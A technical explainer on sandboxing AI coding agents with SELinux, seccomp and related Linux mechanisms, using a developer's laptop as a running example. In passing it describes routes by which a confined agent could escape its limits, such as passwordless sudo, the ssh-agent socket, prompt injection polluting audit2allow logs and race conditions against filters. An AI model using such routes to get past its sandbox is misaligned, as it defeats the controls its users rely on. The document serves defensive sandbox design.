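# Confining AI agents with operating-system policy: SELinux, seccomp, Landlock and the macOS, iOS and Android sandboxes

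## Why a program can do whatever its user can

An operating system shares one computer among many programs. It gives each program processor time, memory and access to files and networks. Linux, macOS, Android and iOS can also limit what a program may read, write, run or connect to, regardless of the rights of the person who started it. Engineers call such a set of limits a sandbox.

Operating-system tools for confining programs are older than AI agents, the programs that now need them most. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as shell commands, and ordinary software called the harness carries them out and returns the results to the model. A shell command is a typed line like `rm -r build`, which deletes a directory named build.

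Suppose a developer, Ana, runs a coding agent on her Linux laptop under her own login. She wants it to edit the files in `~/project` (`~` is her home directory). It should never read `~/.ssh`, which holds the private keys she uses to log in to servers. Over the network, it should reach only a package registry, the server her build tools download libraries from. A Linux machine with ordinary settings enforces none of these rules.

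### One file read, from program to disk

Suppose the model picks the command `cat ~/project/notes.txt`, which prints a text file. The harness starts a shell, and the shell starts `cat`. Each running program is a process, and every process carries user IDs, which are numbers that tie it to an account. According to the Linux manual page *credentials(7)*, a new process gets copies of its parent's user IDs. Ana's terminal has her ID because she logged in. The harness inherits it because she started the harness from the terminal, and the shell and `cat` inherit it in turn.

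A program such as `cat` cannot access the disk directly. Only the kernel can, because this core of the operating system is the one part that runs with full control of the hardware. Saltzer and Schroeder described the mechanism behind this in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975. The processor has a bit that marks the running program as privileged or not. When the bit is off, a program cannot change the registers that confine it to its own region of memory. It can turn the bit on only through an operation that, in the same step, transfers control to the supervisor (their word for what is now the kernel) at an entry point planned in advance, so the program cannot use the privilege to run its own code.

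A request that enters this way is a system call. Programs mostly make system calls through library functions, as *syscalls(2)* notes, so `cat` calls a function named `open` and then one named `read`, and these make the system calls. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, observe that almost every attempt to read stored data goes through the one `read` call, with memory mapping as the exception. This is true whether the model runs `cat`, `grep` or a Python script it has just written.

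When a program calls `open`, the kernel first finds the file that the path refers to. According to *path_resolution(7)*, it starts at the root directory, or at the process's current directory if the path is relative, and looks up one component at a time (`home`, then `ana`, then `project`). The process needs search permission on each directory along the way, or the call fails. If a component is a symbolic link, a file that points to another path, the kernel follows it, up to a limit of 40 links per path. It ends with the inode, its internal record of the file, which is the same whichever name led to it.

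The kernel then checks the file's permission bits. A file has three bits (read, write and execute) for its owner, three for a group and three for everybody else. If the process's user ID matches the owner's, the kernel uses the owner's bits. Ana owns `notes.txt`, the process has her user ID, and the owner's bits permit reading, so the kernel gives `cat` a small number that stands for the open file. `cat` passes that number to `read`, and the kernel copies the file's contents into `cat`'s memory.

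### The same read, one directory over

If the path instead leads to a private key in `~/.ssh` that only its owner, Ana, may read or write, the kernel goes through the same steps, compares the same two numbers and opens the key. It is working as designed. The permission check depends only on the user ID of the process making the request, which is Ana's whether she typed the command or the model chose it.

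This scheme is called discretionary access control. A file's owner sets its permissions, which apply to every program the owner runs. Jordan (1987), in *A Guide to Understanding Discretionary Access Control in Trusted Systems*, a manual for the US National Computer Security Center, called it fundamentally flawed for the reason that matters to Ana. In her example, a user named Doe keeps a sensitive file that only he may read. Another user, Drake, writes a handy utility with a hidden routine that copies Doe's file into one of Drake's own, and he gives Doe's processes permission to write to that second file. Then he persuades Doe to try the utility. It runs with Doe's rights, so it can copy the file without any program exceeding its permissions. A useful program with a hidden function like this is called a Trojan horse.

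If Ana took away her own read permission on the keys, her `ssh` command would stop working. The agent could also restore the permission, since an owner may change a file's permission bits and the agent's processes count as the owner. *The Inevitability of Failure* (Loscocco, Smalley and colleagues, 1998), written at the US National Security Agency, makes the general point that an application can change a discretionary policy without its user's approval or knowledge.

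Permission bits are even less help with her rule about the registry, because they apply to files, and an ordinary account may open a connection to any address on the internet. If she starts the agent as root, the administrator's account, most of the file checks no longer apply either, because root traditionally bypasses them.

### Rules the owner cannot relax

The alternative is mandatory access control, which here means rules that the kernel enforces and that neither the confined program nor its user can relax. The term has a military history. Jordan replays the story of Doe and Drake on a machine with two sensitivity levels, with Doe and his file at the upper level and Drake and his file at the lower. The utility can still read Doe's file, but the kernel blocks it from writing the contents to Drake's, because a process at the upper level may not write to a file at the lower. The rule prevents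 the leak but still allows the read, so it isn't the protection Ana wants for her keys.

Loscocco and colleagues found the military definition too narrow. They call a policy mandatory if an administrator tightly controls its logic and security attributes. NIST, the US standards institute, includes definitions in both senses in its glossary entry *mandatory access control (MAC)*. Under the fullest of these, a program or user subject to the policy cannot pass information to unauthorised parties, hand on its privileges, change security attributes, or change the rules.

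On a laptop, Ana is both the everyday user and the administrator who sets the mandatory rules. Loscocco and colleagues argue that these rules still help if the system separates the two roles, because software she starts as an everyday user then cannot change the rules she set as administrator. This works only if the agent cannot enter the administrator role. If Ana has set up `sudo`, the command that runs other commands as root, to work without a password, the agent can use it to enter that role and change the rules.

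Linux has a standard place for such rules. Wright, Cowan and colleagues (2002), in *Linux Security Modules*, describe a framework of hooks: calls inserted in the kernel's code just ahead of the point where it would touch an object. At each hook a security module gets to permit or refuse the operation. For `open` the order is

1. find the inode,
2. check for errors,
3. check the permission bits,
4. call the hook,
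5. access the file.

The kernel checks the permission bits first and never reaches the hook if they deny access, so a module can take access away but can almost never grant it. The narrow exception is for capabilities, the special powers into which Linux divides root's authority. Apart from that exception, a policy built on these hooks can give Ana's agent less access than Ana has, but never more.

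The hook also comes after the name lookup. Wright and colleagues rejected the easier design of checking requests where system calls enter the kernel, because a program could change its request between the check and its use. Checking there would also duplicate lookups and lack context that the kernel assembles only later. By the time the hook runs, the kernel has already followed any links, so if a program opens a key file through a link from `~/project` to `~/.ssh`, the module checks the key file itself rather than the path the program supplied.

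Other operations have their own hooks. The kernel calls one hook before it creates a directory, so that the module can refuse, and another afterwards, so that the module can record something about the new directory. The framework adds blank security fields to processes, files, sockets and other objects to hold such records, and SELinux stores its labels in them. AppArmor and Landlock, two other Linux mechanisms, also work through hooks.

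### By user, by application, by process

A kernel that can refuse requests needs a way to choose which rules apply to each one. Under a per-user policy, the rules depend on the account a program runs under, as with permission bits. Under a per-application policy, they depend on the program, regardless of who started it. A per-process policy applies to one running process, and every process it starts inherits the policy.

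Suppose Ana and the agent are each running `git`, the version-control tool, under the same account and from the same program file. Per-user rules treat the two processes alike, and so does a simple per-application rule for `git`. A per-process rule on the agent's shell applies to the agent's `git` but not to Ana's.

The aim of all such narrowing is least privilege, Saltzer and Schroeder's principle that every program and every user should operate with the fewest privileges the job requires. Jordan applied the principle to Trojan horses in 1987, arguing that if the system gave each process a small domain containing only the objects it needs, a malicious program could reach only those objects. People now try to build much the same kind of domain around AI agents.

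Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend basing access decisions on permission rather than exclusion, which affects how Ana should write her rule about the keys. If she permits her whole home directory except `~/.ssh`, she may well forget another secret that has collected there, such as the file with her cloud password, and the agent can read it without anyone noticing. If she instead permits only `~/project` and the system files her tools need, forgetting an item causes a failed build, which is annoying but gets fixed the same day.

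### What an agent changes

Jordan recommends testing, configuration management and trusted distribution against Trojan horses. These measures address harmful code that is already in the program when it arrives. Ana's harness may contain no such code. The model writes the damaging command during the task, perhaps twenty minutes in, so inspecting the harness at installation could not have found it.

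An agent also runs a lot of commands. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a Linux sandbox built for this situation, and describes how a single task may install packages, run tests, fetch pages or execute freshly generated Python dozens of times a minute, on the same machine as the developer's editor, SSH keys and source code. Ana could insist on approving each command, but people who face a stream of such prompts tend to stop reading them.

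A bad command can have several causes. The model may delete the wrong directory by mistake. It may follow a prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in material the agent reads, such as a web page or a library's documentation. Or Ana herself may have typed "free up some space in my home directory" without thinking it through. A sandbox does not have to tell these cases apart, because it applies the same limit to the same request.

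Pirch and colleagues go further and treat the model as completely untrusted, the way an operating system treats its users. They don't count security instructions in the prompt as enforcement, because only the model applies them and later text can override them. Their evidence comes from four OpenClaw-type assistants, which are open-source agents with access to a user's files, mail and calendar. They leave out coding agents, which they consider more tightly controlled. The analogy also applies to Ana's case, except that an operating system can tell its users apart but can't tell Ana from her model until somebody gives them different accounts or rules.

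Network access is harder to restrict than file access. Agents have legitimate reasons to contact outside servers, and Wang and Zheng warn that a list of permitted addresses is necessary but not sufficient, because a permitted address may also serve something an attacker controls. They worry about combining private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. They concede that confining a single process cannot separate the three, since a legitimate step often needs them all. Ana's rules have the same limit. They keep her keys away from the agent, but the code in `~/project` may also be private, and the registry is an outside party that receives whatever the agent sends it.

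A fixed set of rules also doesn't fit a whole task. In Wang and Zheng's example, installing packages requires network access and write access to the directory where the packages go, but the tests that follow should have neither. Rules that cover both steps must allow everything the installation needs, so the tests run with permissions they don't need. This has led to interest in rules that apply to units smaller than a process and change as the task proceeds.

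### What a sandbox takes on trust

Every sandbox depends on parts it cannot check. Jordan calls these the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that together enforce the policy. For Sandlock, Wang and Zheng list the kernel, the supervisor process that makes run-time decisions, and the agent's own runtime (the harness). They do not consider kernel flaws, side channels (such as leaks through timing), attackers who already hold privileges on the machine, or deliberate attempts to exhaust the kernel's resources.

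Anyone who uses an operating system has to trust its kernel. There is more reason to be suspicious of the harness. It typically starts the sandbox and decides which commands run inside. The harness itself stays outside, where it needs Ana's credentials for the model provider and a network connection that her registry rule would forbid. In all four assistants that Pirch and colleagues examined, the code that controlled file access ran at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming text, so no privilege boundary separated a manipulated model from the check on it. Moving the check into the kernel fixes that problem, provided the harness passes the kernel the right rules.

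The rules also have to be right. Suppose Ana starts the agent in her home directory, and the harness takes the current directory as the workspace, where the agent is meant to work. The workspace then includes `~/.ssh`, and the kernel, applying the rules as written, will let the agent read her keys.

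## SELinux: labels and rules set by the administrator

SELinux (Security-Enhanced Linux) is a security module that labels every process and file and refuses any access that the administrator's rules do not allow. It can express two of Ana's three rules exactly, but it is hard to configure, and an ordinary installation places almost no restrictions on her agent.

The US National Security Agency developed the design in the 1990s. It built two prototypes on the Mach research kernel with a contractor, Secure Computing Corporation, then worked with the University of Utah to move the design to another research system, Fluke. The resulting design was named Flask. It splits access control into two jobs, as Spencer, Smalley and colleagues (1999) describe in *The Flask Security Architecture*. A security server decides whether to permit each access, and the parts of the system that manage files, processes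 and sockets request its decisions and enforce them. An administrator can therefore replace the policy without rewriting the code that enforces it. The agency built Flask into Linux and released the SELinux prototype in December 2000. Loscocco and Smalley (2001) described it in detail in *Integrating Flexible Support for Security Policies into the Linux Operating System*. SELinux has been part of the standard kernel since 2003.

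### Labels, classes and rules

An SELinux label, or security context, has four fields: user, role, type and level. On Red Hat's Linux, a program that Ana starts from her terminal has the context

`unconfined_u:unconfined_r:unconfined_t:s0-s0:c0.c1023`

The SELinux user, `unconfined_u`, is separate from her Linux user ID. The system assigns it at login, and according to Red Hat's *Managing confined and unconfined users* it cannot change afterwards. The role limits which types her processes can take on. Roles have no effect on files, which all carry the placeholder `object_r`. The last field, the level, is used mainly to isolate containers from each other.

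Most decisions depend on the type, and this way of deciding has the name type enforcement. The type of a process is its domain. A rule names a domain, the type of the thing it wants to use, the class of that thing, and a set of permissions:

`allow agent_t agent_project_t:file { read write };`

This allows processes in the domain `agent_t` to read and write files of type `agent_project_t`. The class, here `file`, distinguishes ordinary files from directories, sockets, processes and other objects, and each class has its own permissions. These permissions are fine-grained. For example, appending to a file is a separate permission from writing to it, so a policy can let a program add to a log without letting it erase the log. To delete a file, a process needs `remove_name` on the directory and `unlink` on the file. SELinux denies any access that no rule allows, which is the permission-based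 approach that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

### From the hook to the answer

Suppose the agent runs in `agent_t`, the project files have the type `agent_project_t`, and the model again picks `cat ~/project/notes.txt`. Once the permission bits have let the request through, the kernel calls the LSM hook, and SELinux does the following:

1. It reads the labels of the process and the file. The kernel holds each label as an integer, which stands for the full text.
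2. It looks in a table of earlier answers, the access vector cache, for this pair of labels and the class `file`.
3. If the cache has no entry, the security server works out from the policy everything that `agent_t` may do to such a file. The cache stores the answer as a row of bits, one per permission.
4. It compares the request with those bits and either lets the kernel continue or returns an error.

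A request for a private key fails sooner. The standard policy gives `~/.ssh` its own type, `ssh_home_t`, and no rule lets `agent_t` search a directory of that type, so the lookup stops before it reaches the key. `cat` prints "Permission denied", as it would for an ordinary permission problem, because SELinux returns the usual Linux error codes. A model that reads this may well try `chmod`, which won't work because it changes only the permission bits.

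SELinux also checks permissions again when a program reads or writes a file it has already opened. On ordinary Unix, a program that has opened a file for writing can keep writing to it until the file is closed, even if the owner has since withdrawn permission. Under SELinux, if Ana tightens the policy in the middle of a task, the change applies to files the agent already has open. Loscocco and Smalley listed an exception in their version for files that a program had mapped into its memory. Spencer and colleagues treated withdrawing permissions already in use as one of the hardest parts of their design.

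The checks add little overhead. On a 333 MHz Pentium II, Loscocco and Smalley measured a 2% slowdown when copying a file in 4-kilobyte pieces, 10% in 256-byte pieces, and 18% when two processes passed a number back and forth through a pipe, which is close to a worst case. In *SELinux namespace support*, Smalley (2025) profiled a machine while the build tool `make` checked an already built kernel, which mostly involves looking up files. SELinux functions accounted for 1.35% of the profile.

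### A policy for Ana's agent

When a process starts another program, the new program normally runs in the same domain. Every command the agent starts therefore runs in `agent_t`, including a script the model just wrote. When Ana runs `git` herself, it runs in her domain.

The agent enters `agent_t` through a domain transition, which happens when a process executes a program. Gentoo Wiki's *How does a process get into a certain context* gives three conditions for the transition. The old domain must have permission to execute the program file, the policy must list the file's type as an entry point for the new domain, and the old domain must have permission to move to the new one.

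Loscocco and Smalley explain why the entry-point condition is necessary. Nearly every program has to execute the system's dynamic loader, which brings in shared libraries. Without a separate rule on entry points, a process could enter a domain by running the loader instead of the intended program.

Here is the core of a policy for Ana:

```
type agent_t, domain;              # the agent and all it starts
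type agent_exec_t, file_type;      # the agent's launcher
type agent_project_t, file_type;   # ~/project and its contents
role unconfined_r types agent_t;   # Ana's role may use agent_t

# Running the launcher moves the process into agent_t.
type_transition unconfined_t agent_exec_t:process agent_t;
allow unconfined_t agent_exec_t:file { getattr open read execute };
allow unconfined_t agent_t:process transition;
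allow agent_t agent_exec_t:file
    { entrypoint getattr open read execute map };

# The agent may reach the project and edit what is in it.
allow agent_t { home_root_t user_home_dir_t }:dir { getattr search };
allow agent_t agent_project_t:dir
    { create getattr open read search write add_name remove_name rmdir };
allow agent_t agent_project_t:file
    { create getattr setattr open read write append rename unlink };

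# It may connect to web ports, on any server.
allow agent_t self:tcp_socket
    { create connect getopt setopt read write };
allow agent_t http_port_t:tcp_socket name_connect;

# No rule mentions ssh_home_t, the type of ~/.ssh.
```

A working version would be several times longer, because the agent also needs shells, compilers, shared libraries, temporary files, a terminal and a way to look up server names. Loscocco and Smalley needed six rules just to let an administrator run `insmod`, a small program that loads kernel modules.

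The policy matches her file rules exactly. A new file takes the type of its directory by default, so the agent can keep editing what it creates. She forgot about the file with her cloud password, but the agent can't open it because no rule gives `agent_t` access.

It also closes the gap that passwordless `sudo` left open. An agent that became root would still have no access to her keys, because a change of user ID does not by itself change the domain. In Red Hat's demonstration, a confined administrator runs `sudo -i` and becomes root but keeps the same context. SELinux has a separate permission for each of root's special powers, and this policy gives `agent_t` none of these permissions.

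Of Ana's rules, the registry rule is the one SELinux enforces least well. SELinux can label ports, network addresses and network interfaces, but not host names, and a registry may share its addresses with other sites or change them. Ana can limit the agent to web ports, as above, but it can then contact any web server. She could instead allow only one local port and run an egress proxy behind it, which is a filtering program that checks host names.

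In this policy the harness runs in `agent_t` along with its commands. The harness needs Ana's credentials for the model provider, so `agent_t` must be able to read them, which means every command can read them too. To avoid this, she would need separate domains for the harness and the shells it starts, with a second transition between them.

The policy also does not cover what happens to the agent's work afterwards. When Ana builds the project from her own terminal, the code the agent wrote runs in her domain, where it can read `~/.ssh`. The example policy of 2001 addressed a similar problem by preventing administrators' processes from executing programs that ordinary users had created. A rule like that would not suit Ana, because she wants to run the code the agent writes.

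### Scripts, relabelling and root

The transition depends on the label of the program file, and many agents are scripts. If Ana types `python3 agent.py`, the kernel executes the Python interpreter, which reads `agent.py` as data, so the label on `agent.py` causes no transition. Labelling the interpreter instead would be worse, because every Python program she started would run in `agent_t`. If she makes the script executable and starts it directly, SELinux uses the script's own label and the transition works. The confinement therefore depends on how she starts the agent. The command `sepolicy transition`, documented in *sepolicy-transition(8)*, lists the domains that a given domain can enter, so she can at least check that `agent_t` cannot transition to any other.

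She also has to label the project. Most files in a home directory share one general type, so a rule for that type would open nearly all of her home directory to the agent. She can relabel her own files from her shell, but a system tool resets labels from a configuration file that matches paths to types. When it runs, it will overwrite her labels unless she has added `~/project` to that file, which requires root.

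Loading the policy also requires root. Mandatory access control is meant to reserve policy changes for the administrator, but this makes small adjustments tedious. SELinux has switches called booleans that turn prepared groups of rules on and off without a new policy. Ana could write one for network access, then turn it on while the agent installs packages and off while it runs the tests. But the boolean would affect every process in `agent_t`, so a second agent still installing packages would lose its connection when she turned it off.

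AppArmor, the main alternative on Linux, does not use labels. An AppArmor profile belongs to a program and lists the paths that program may use, so Ana could add `~/project` to the profile without relabeling any files. But protection then depends on a file's location. If she moves a key from `~/.ssh` into the project, AppArmor applies the project's rule to it, while under SELinux the key keeps its old label and the agent still cannot open it. Neither system protects a copy of the key, because the copy is a new file in the project directory.

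### Why the default leaves the agent alone

A developer may already be running SELinux without noticing. Red Hat's systems ship with the targeted policy, which confines system services such as web servers but assigns every person who logs in, including administrators, to the SELinux user `unconfined_u`. Their programs run in the `unconfined_t` domain, which has permission for almost everything. A coding agent started from one of their terminals inherits that domain and can read `~/.ssh`.

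An unconfined user can still start a confined program if the policy defines a transition for it, and the policy above relies on this. SELinux policies have done this from the start. Loscocco and Smalley's example policy moved the Netscape browser into its own domain whenever a user started it. Users could label a file with one type to keep the browser from reading it, or with another to let the browser write to it. Ana wants similar controls for her agent, which, like the browser, handles material from strangers.

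Administrators can also confine a person by assigning their account to one of the eight SELinux users that Red Hat's policy defines. A `guest_u` user has no network access and can't become root. An `xguest_u` user can reach the network only through a web browser. A `user_u` user has ordinary network access but can't use `su` or `sudo`. A `staff_u` user has the same access plus `sudo`.

These policies apply per user and don't solve Ana's problem. If her account is mapped to `user_u`, she and her agent both lose `sudo` but can still read her keys. A separate `guest_u` account for the agent would keep it from reading her keys but would also block its access to the registry.

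### Keeping two agents apart

Suppose Ana runs a second agent on a client's code in `~/client`. She could write another domain and another file type, but doing this for ten projects would be impractical. Using the level field is simpler. It contains a sensitivity, which is always `s0` in the targeted policy, and can also contain categories, numbered from `c0` to `c1023`. A process may use a file only if the process's categories include all of the file's categories. The type rules still apply, so categories can only take access away.

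Container software on SELinux systems routinely uses categories to keep containers apart. A container is a group of processes with its own restricted view of the machine. A typical setup runs every container in one domain and gives all their files one type. The software assigns each container a different pair of categories and puts the same pair on its files. A process with `c12,c300` cannot open a file with `c45,c871`, even though the type rule allows it. There are 523,776 possible pairs, so a great many containers can share one domain.

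Ana could do the same by hand by labeling `~/project` with `c1` and `~/client` with `c2`. Her own shell has the full range, `c0.c1023`, so she could open both. An agent she starts inherits that range, so the launcher has to cut it down to one category, and the policy has to mark `agent_t` as a domain subject to the category check. If she forgets either step, the agents run normally but with no separation between them.

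The labels also help if the container software has a flaw. A process that escapes its restricted view through a mistake in how that software handles files keeps its domain and categories, so SELinux can still deny it access to the host's files. But SELinux is part of the kernel, so an attacker who uses a kernel flaw to take control of the kernel can switch SELinux off.

### How people fare with it

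Ana is a developer and has probably never written an SELinux rule. In *Empowering End Users to Confine Their Own Applications*, Schreuders, McGill and Payne (2011) tested people in roughly her position. The 39 participants, mostly IT students and members of Linux and security groups, each used SELinux, AppArmor and FBAC-LSM in random order after watching training videos. FBAC-LSM is the researchers' own system, in which the user picks descriptions such as "web browser" or "game". With each system, participants had to confine the Opera browser and a Tetris game that the researchers had turned into a Trojan horse.

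| | SELinux | AppArmor | FBAC-LSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability score, out of 100 | 34.58 | 54.93 | 70.21 |
| Participants with an enforced browser policy | 7 of 31 | 25 of 38 | 35 of 39 |
| Policies under which the browser still ran | 3 of 7 | 14 of 25 | 34 of 35 |
| Sensitive resources still exposed, on average | 43.0 | 30.3 | 14.3 |
| Average time in minutes | 45.2 | 29.3 | 40.1 |

With SELinux, three of 31 people ended up with a working, confined browser. Seven others wrote rules that apparently stopped the virtual machine from starting. Some left their policy in permissive mode, in which SELinux logs violations without blocking them, and may not have noticed.

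The results call for caution because the researchers designed the winning system, although they kept this from the participants. Participants used the SELinux tools from Fedora 11, released in 2009, and had to do part of the work on the command line. A conflict with an existing rule also kept 22 people from confining the game with SELinux, so the Trojan horse comparison is effectively between the other two systems. The study measured people writing policies from scratch, so it doesn't show how well a policy works when a specialist writes it and Ana only installs it.

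The AppArmor result matters most for agents. AppArmor's tools watched a program run, then proposed rules that would let it do the same again, and the user approved or rejected each one. Of the participants who got an enforced AppArmor policy for the game, 74% had allowed the game to read the system's file of password hashes. They included security professionals and system administrators. Some participants clicked "Allow" as fast as they could, which Schreuders and colleagues think explains AppArmor's short times.

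SELinux has a similar tool, `audit2allow`, which turns logged refusals into rules. Writing a policy this way is risky for an agent because its commands depend on the task and on whatever it has just read, whereas a browser does much the same thing every day. The log will miss access that later tasks need, and if the agent follows a prompt injection during logging, the tool will propose rules that permit the injected actions.

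Finished policies are also hard to read. Jain, Sum and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Security Policy Analysis*, note that they often run to thousands of statements. They trained classifiers to spot mistakes such as mislabelled files or missing transition rules, and report 95% accuracy. But they tested on synthetic policies, each built to isolate a particular property, so accuracy may differ on a real system where several mistakes interact. Such mistakes are easy to miss, and one of the paper's own sample rules uses the type of the financial data where the text calls for the type of the financial process.

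### Policies for agents, and policies inside policies

Published SELinux policies for coding agents are scarce. WarGloom's *selinux-agent-confinement* is a policy generator for agents such as opencode and aider. Its policies are much like the one above: they label the project directories and close the rest of the home directory. The page that lists the generator shows zero installs. It is a "skill", a package of instructions for an AI agent to follow, so an agent may draft the rules meant to confine it, and Ana ought to read them before she loads them as root. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) presents rules for an agent's tool calls, a level above the operating system, in a syntax modelled on SELinux's.

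The scarcity isn't surprising, because a company that ships an agent to many developers cannot assume that their machines run SELinux. On machines that do, installation would require root and a change to the machine-wide policy.

SELinux namespaces would remove part of that obstacle. A namespace is a group of processes with its own SELinux policy, cache and enforcing or permissive mode. Container software could create one for each container and load a policy made for it, so an agent's sandbox could come with its own rules. The host's policy would still apply, so a mistake in those rules could not give the sandbox more access than the host allows.

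Work on this restarted in mid-2024 after a long pause, and Smalley asked other kernel developers for comments on 44 patches in January 2025. By August the patches were on their seventh version. On one test machine, compiling a kernel took about as long inside a namespace (121.9 seconds) as on an unmodified system (123.9 seconds). A web server handled about 13% fewer requests per second inside a namespace, but results on the unmodified system varied by about 9% from run to run.

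In March 2026, kernel developers were still debating how a program should ask for a new namespace. Smalley (2026) said in that discussion, in *LSM namespacing API*, that he believed AppArmor and TOMOYO, another Linux security module, already had namespaces in the standard kernel. In July, Moore (2026) wrote in *security*, a mailing-list thread about namespace hooks for LSM, that a set of SELinux patches depended on those hooks, which were still under review.

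## seccomp: filtering a process's system calls

seccomp, short for secure computing, is a part of the Linux kernel that limits which system calls a process can make. A process sets the limit on itself, without root, labels or a machine-wide policy, so Ana's harness could use it on almost any Linux laptop. The drawback is that a seccomp filter cannot tell `~/project` from `~/.ssh`.

seccomp checks requests at the point where system calls enter the kernel. Wright and colleagues rejected checking there when they designed the LSM hooks, partly because a program could change its request after the check but before the kernel used it. seccomp avoids this problem by examining only plain numbers that the program can no longer change, and this restriction also explains most of its limits.

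### From four calls to a program

The original seccomp of 2005 had only one mode, called strict mode. According to the Linux manual page *seccomp(2)*, a thread in strict mode may only read, write, exit and return from a signal handler. The kernel kills the thread if it makes any other system call. The thread can still use files and connections that are already open, but it cannot open new ones. Strict mode suits number-crunching programs that run untrusted code, but it is too restrictive for an agent, whose harness could not even start `cat`, because starting a program requires a system call that strict mode forbids.

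Filter mode, which arrived in Linux 3.5 in 2012, replaces the fixed list with a small program called a filter. Filters use the instruction set of the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), which the kernel already used to select network packets. Each time the process makes a system call, the kernel first runs the filter on a read-only record of 64 bytes:

| Field | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| `nr` | 4 bytes | The number of the system call |
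| `arch` | 4 bytes | The processor architecture whose calling convention the program used |
| `instruction_pointer` | 8 bytes | The address of the instruction that made the call |
| `args` | 6 × 8 bytes | Up to six arguments, as raw numbers |

A filter can load four bytes from this record, compare them with a constant, jump forward and return a value. It can't jump backward, so it always finishes, and it may have at most 4,096 instructions. The value it returns names one of eight actions, listed here from highest precedence to lowest, without their common prefix `SECCOMP_RET_`:

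| Action | What happens to the call |
|---|---|
| `KILL_PROCESS` | It does not run, and the kernel ends the whole process |
| `KILL_THREAD` | It does not run, and the kernel ends the thread that made it |
| `TRAP` | It does not run, and the kernel sends the thread a signal that the program can handle |
| `ERRNO` | It does not run, and the program gets an error number chosen by the filter |
| `USER_NOTIF` | It waits while a supervisor process decides |
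| `TRACE` | It waits while a tracer, a process such as a debugger, decides |
| `LOG` | It runs, and the kernel logs it |
| `ALLOW` | It runs |

A process can have several filters. The kernel runs all of them on every call and takes the action with the highest precedence.

For an agent, `ERRNO` is usually the best way to refuse a system call, because the command fails with a message that the harness can pass to the model. But the filter's author chooses the error, and a bad choice can mislead the model. The manual page's example filter blocks programs from starting and returns error 99, so running `whoami` fails with "Cannot assign requested address". A model that read this might well look for a network fault.

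### Adding filters and keeping them

To confine one command, a harness can take these steps:

1. It creates a child process.
2. The child sets a flag on itself named `no_new_privs`.
3. The child installs the filter.
4. The child calls `execve`, which replaces its program with the shell.

The harness stays unfiltered. The filter persists across `execve`, and every process the shell starts inherits it. Because seccomp applies per process, it doesn't affect Ana's own commands. A harness that filters itself instead must pass an extra option to cover its other running threads.

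The `no_new_privs` flag in step 2 protects programs such as `sudo`, which carry a set-user-ID bit. This bit makes the kernel run a program with the rights of the file's owner, usually root, whoever starts it. If an ordinary user could impose a filter on such a program, the filter could intercept the call that gives up root's identity and return success without running it. The program would then handle the user's input while still root. The kernel therefore accepts a filter only from a process that holds an administrator's capability or has set `no_new_privs`.

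Once a process has the flag, it cannot gain privileges by starting a program, and neither it nor its children can clear the flag. The agent in Ana's setup can therefore still start passwordless `sudo` but cannot use it to become root.

The kernel lets a process add seccomp filters but not remove them. If removal were possible, a hostile command could begin by removing its own filter. Adding filters is safe because a new filter can only take permissions away.

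This fits tasks that need less access as they go on. A script could install packages, add a filter that refuses network sockets, and then run the tests. It could not install more packages afterwards, but the harness could start a new command with a new filter to do that.

### A filter against Unix domain sockets

A Unix domain socket is a channel between programs on the same machine, and it leaves a gap in Ana's rule about her keys. Like many developers, she runs `ssh-agent`, a program unrelated to AI that keeps her unlocked keys in memory and uses them on behalf of any of her processes that connects to its socket. Her coding agent could use it to log in to her servers without reading `~/.ssh`.

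*Traps and Pitfalls*, Garfinkel's 2003 paper on building sandboxes, lists Unix domain sockets among the indirect routes that designers overlook. A confined process may use such a socket to get another process to act for it, or to receive files that the other process has already opened.

A program normally creates a socket with the call `socket(family, type, protocol)`. The family is a plain number, which is 1 for Unix domain sockets, 2 for internet connections over IPv4 and 10 for IPv6. A filter can therefore check it. This one, adapted from the example in the manual page, is for an ordinary 64-bit PC:

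```
0  load arch
1  if it is not x86-64, go to 8
2  load nr
3  if it is 0x40000000 or more, go to 8
4  if it is not 41 (socket), go to 7
5  load the lower half of args[0]
6  if it is 1 (Unix domain), go to 9
7  return ALLOW
8  return KILL_PROCESS
9  return ERRNO, with error 1 (operation not permitted)
```

Instructions 0 and 1 check the architecture because a 64-bit PC also accepts calls in the older 32-bit convention, which numbers them differently. In that convention, call 41 duplicates a file descriptor. According to *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, omitting this check is the biggest pitfall in writing filters. The filter above kills any process that uses the 32-bit convention, so 32-bit programs won't run under it.

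Instructions 2 and 3 handle a third convention, x32, which has the same architecture value but sets an extra bit in the call number. Without instruction 3, a program could request a socket using a call number that instruction 4 would not match.

Most calls leave the filter at instruction 4. `read`, for example, is number 0, so the filter jumps to 7 and allows it.

Instruction 5 loads only the lower four bytes of the eight-byte argument, because `socket` takes a four-byte number and the kernel ignores the upper four. A filter that compared all eight bytes could miss a family that the kernel treats as 1. If the agent's package installer opens an internet connection, the family is 2 or 10, so instruction 6 does not match and the call runs.

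The filter has no effect on sockets that were already open when the process installed it, so the harness should close any that should not be shared. A second call, `socketpair`, creates two connected Unix domain sockets and would need the same check. Refusing it is more disruptive because programs use it to communicate with processes they start. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has an optional Linux filter with a similar purpose.

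This filter is a deny-list, since it allows any system call it does not name. The manual page strongly recommends an allow-list instead. A deny-list needs an update whenever the kernel gains a dangerous system call, and a program can often write the same value in a form the list doesn't match.

### Why a filter cannot protect `~/.ssh`

When the agent runs `cat` on a private key, the C library makes the system call `openat`. It passes the starting directory, some flags, and the permissions for a new file as numbers. The path is text, so it passes a pointer, which is the address in `cat`'s memory where the text begins. The filter receives that address but has no instruction for reading what is stored there, and it can't work out the path from the address because any path can be stored at any address.

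Letting filters read memory would not help, because the text can change after the check:

1. One thread calls `openat` with the path of a file in `~/project`.
2. The filter reads the path and allows the call.
3. Another thread in the same process replaces the text with the path of a key.
4. The kernel reads the path from memory and opens the key.

A seccomp filter cannot follow pointers in a system call's arguments. The kernel documentation presents this ban as a deliberate protection against time-of-check to time-of-use races, in which another thread changes the memory after the filter checks it but before the kernel uses it. The numbers the filter receives are safe from this race because the kernel saved them when the call began and no other thread can alter them.

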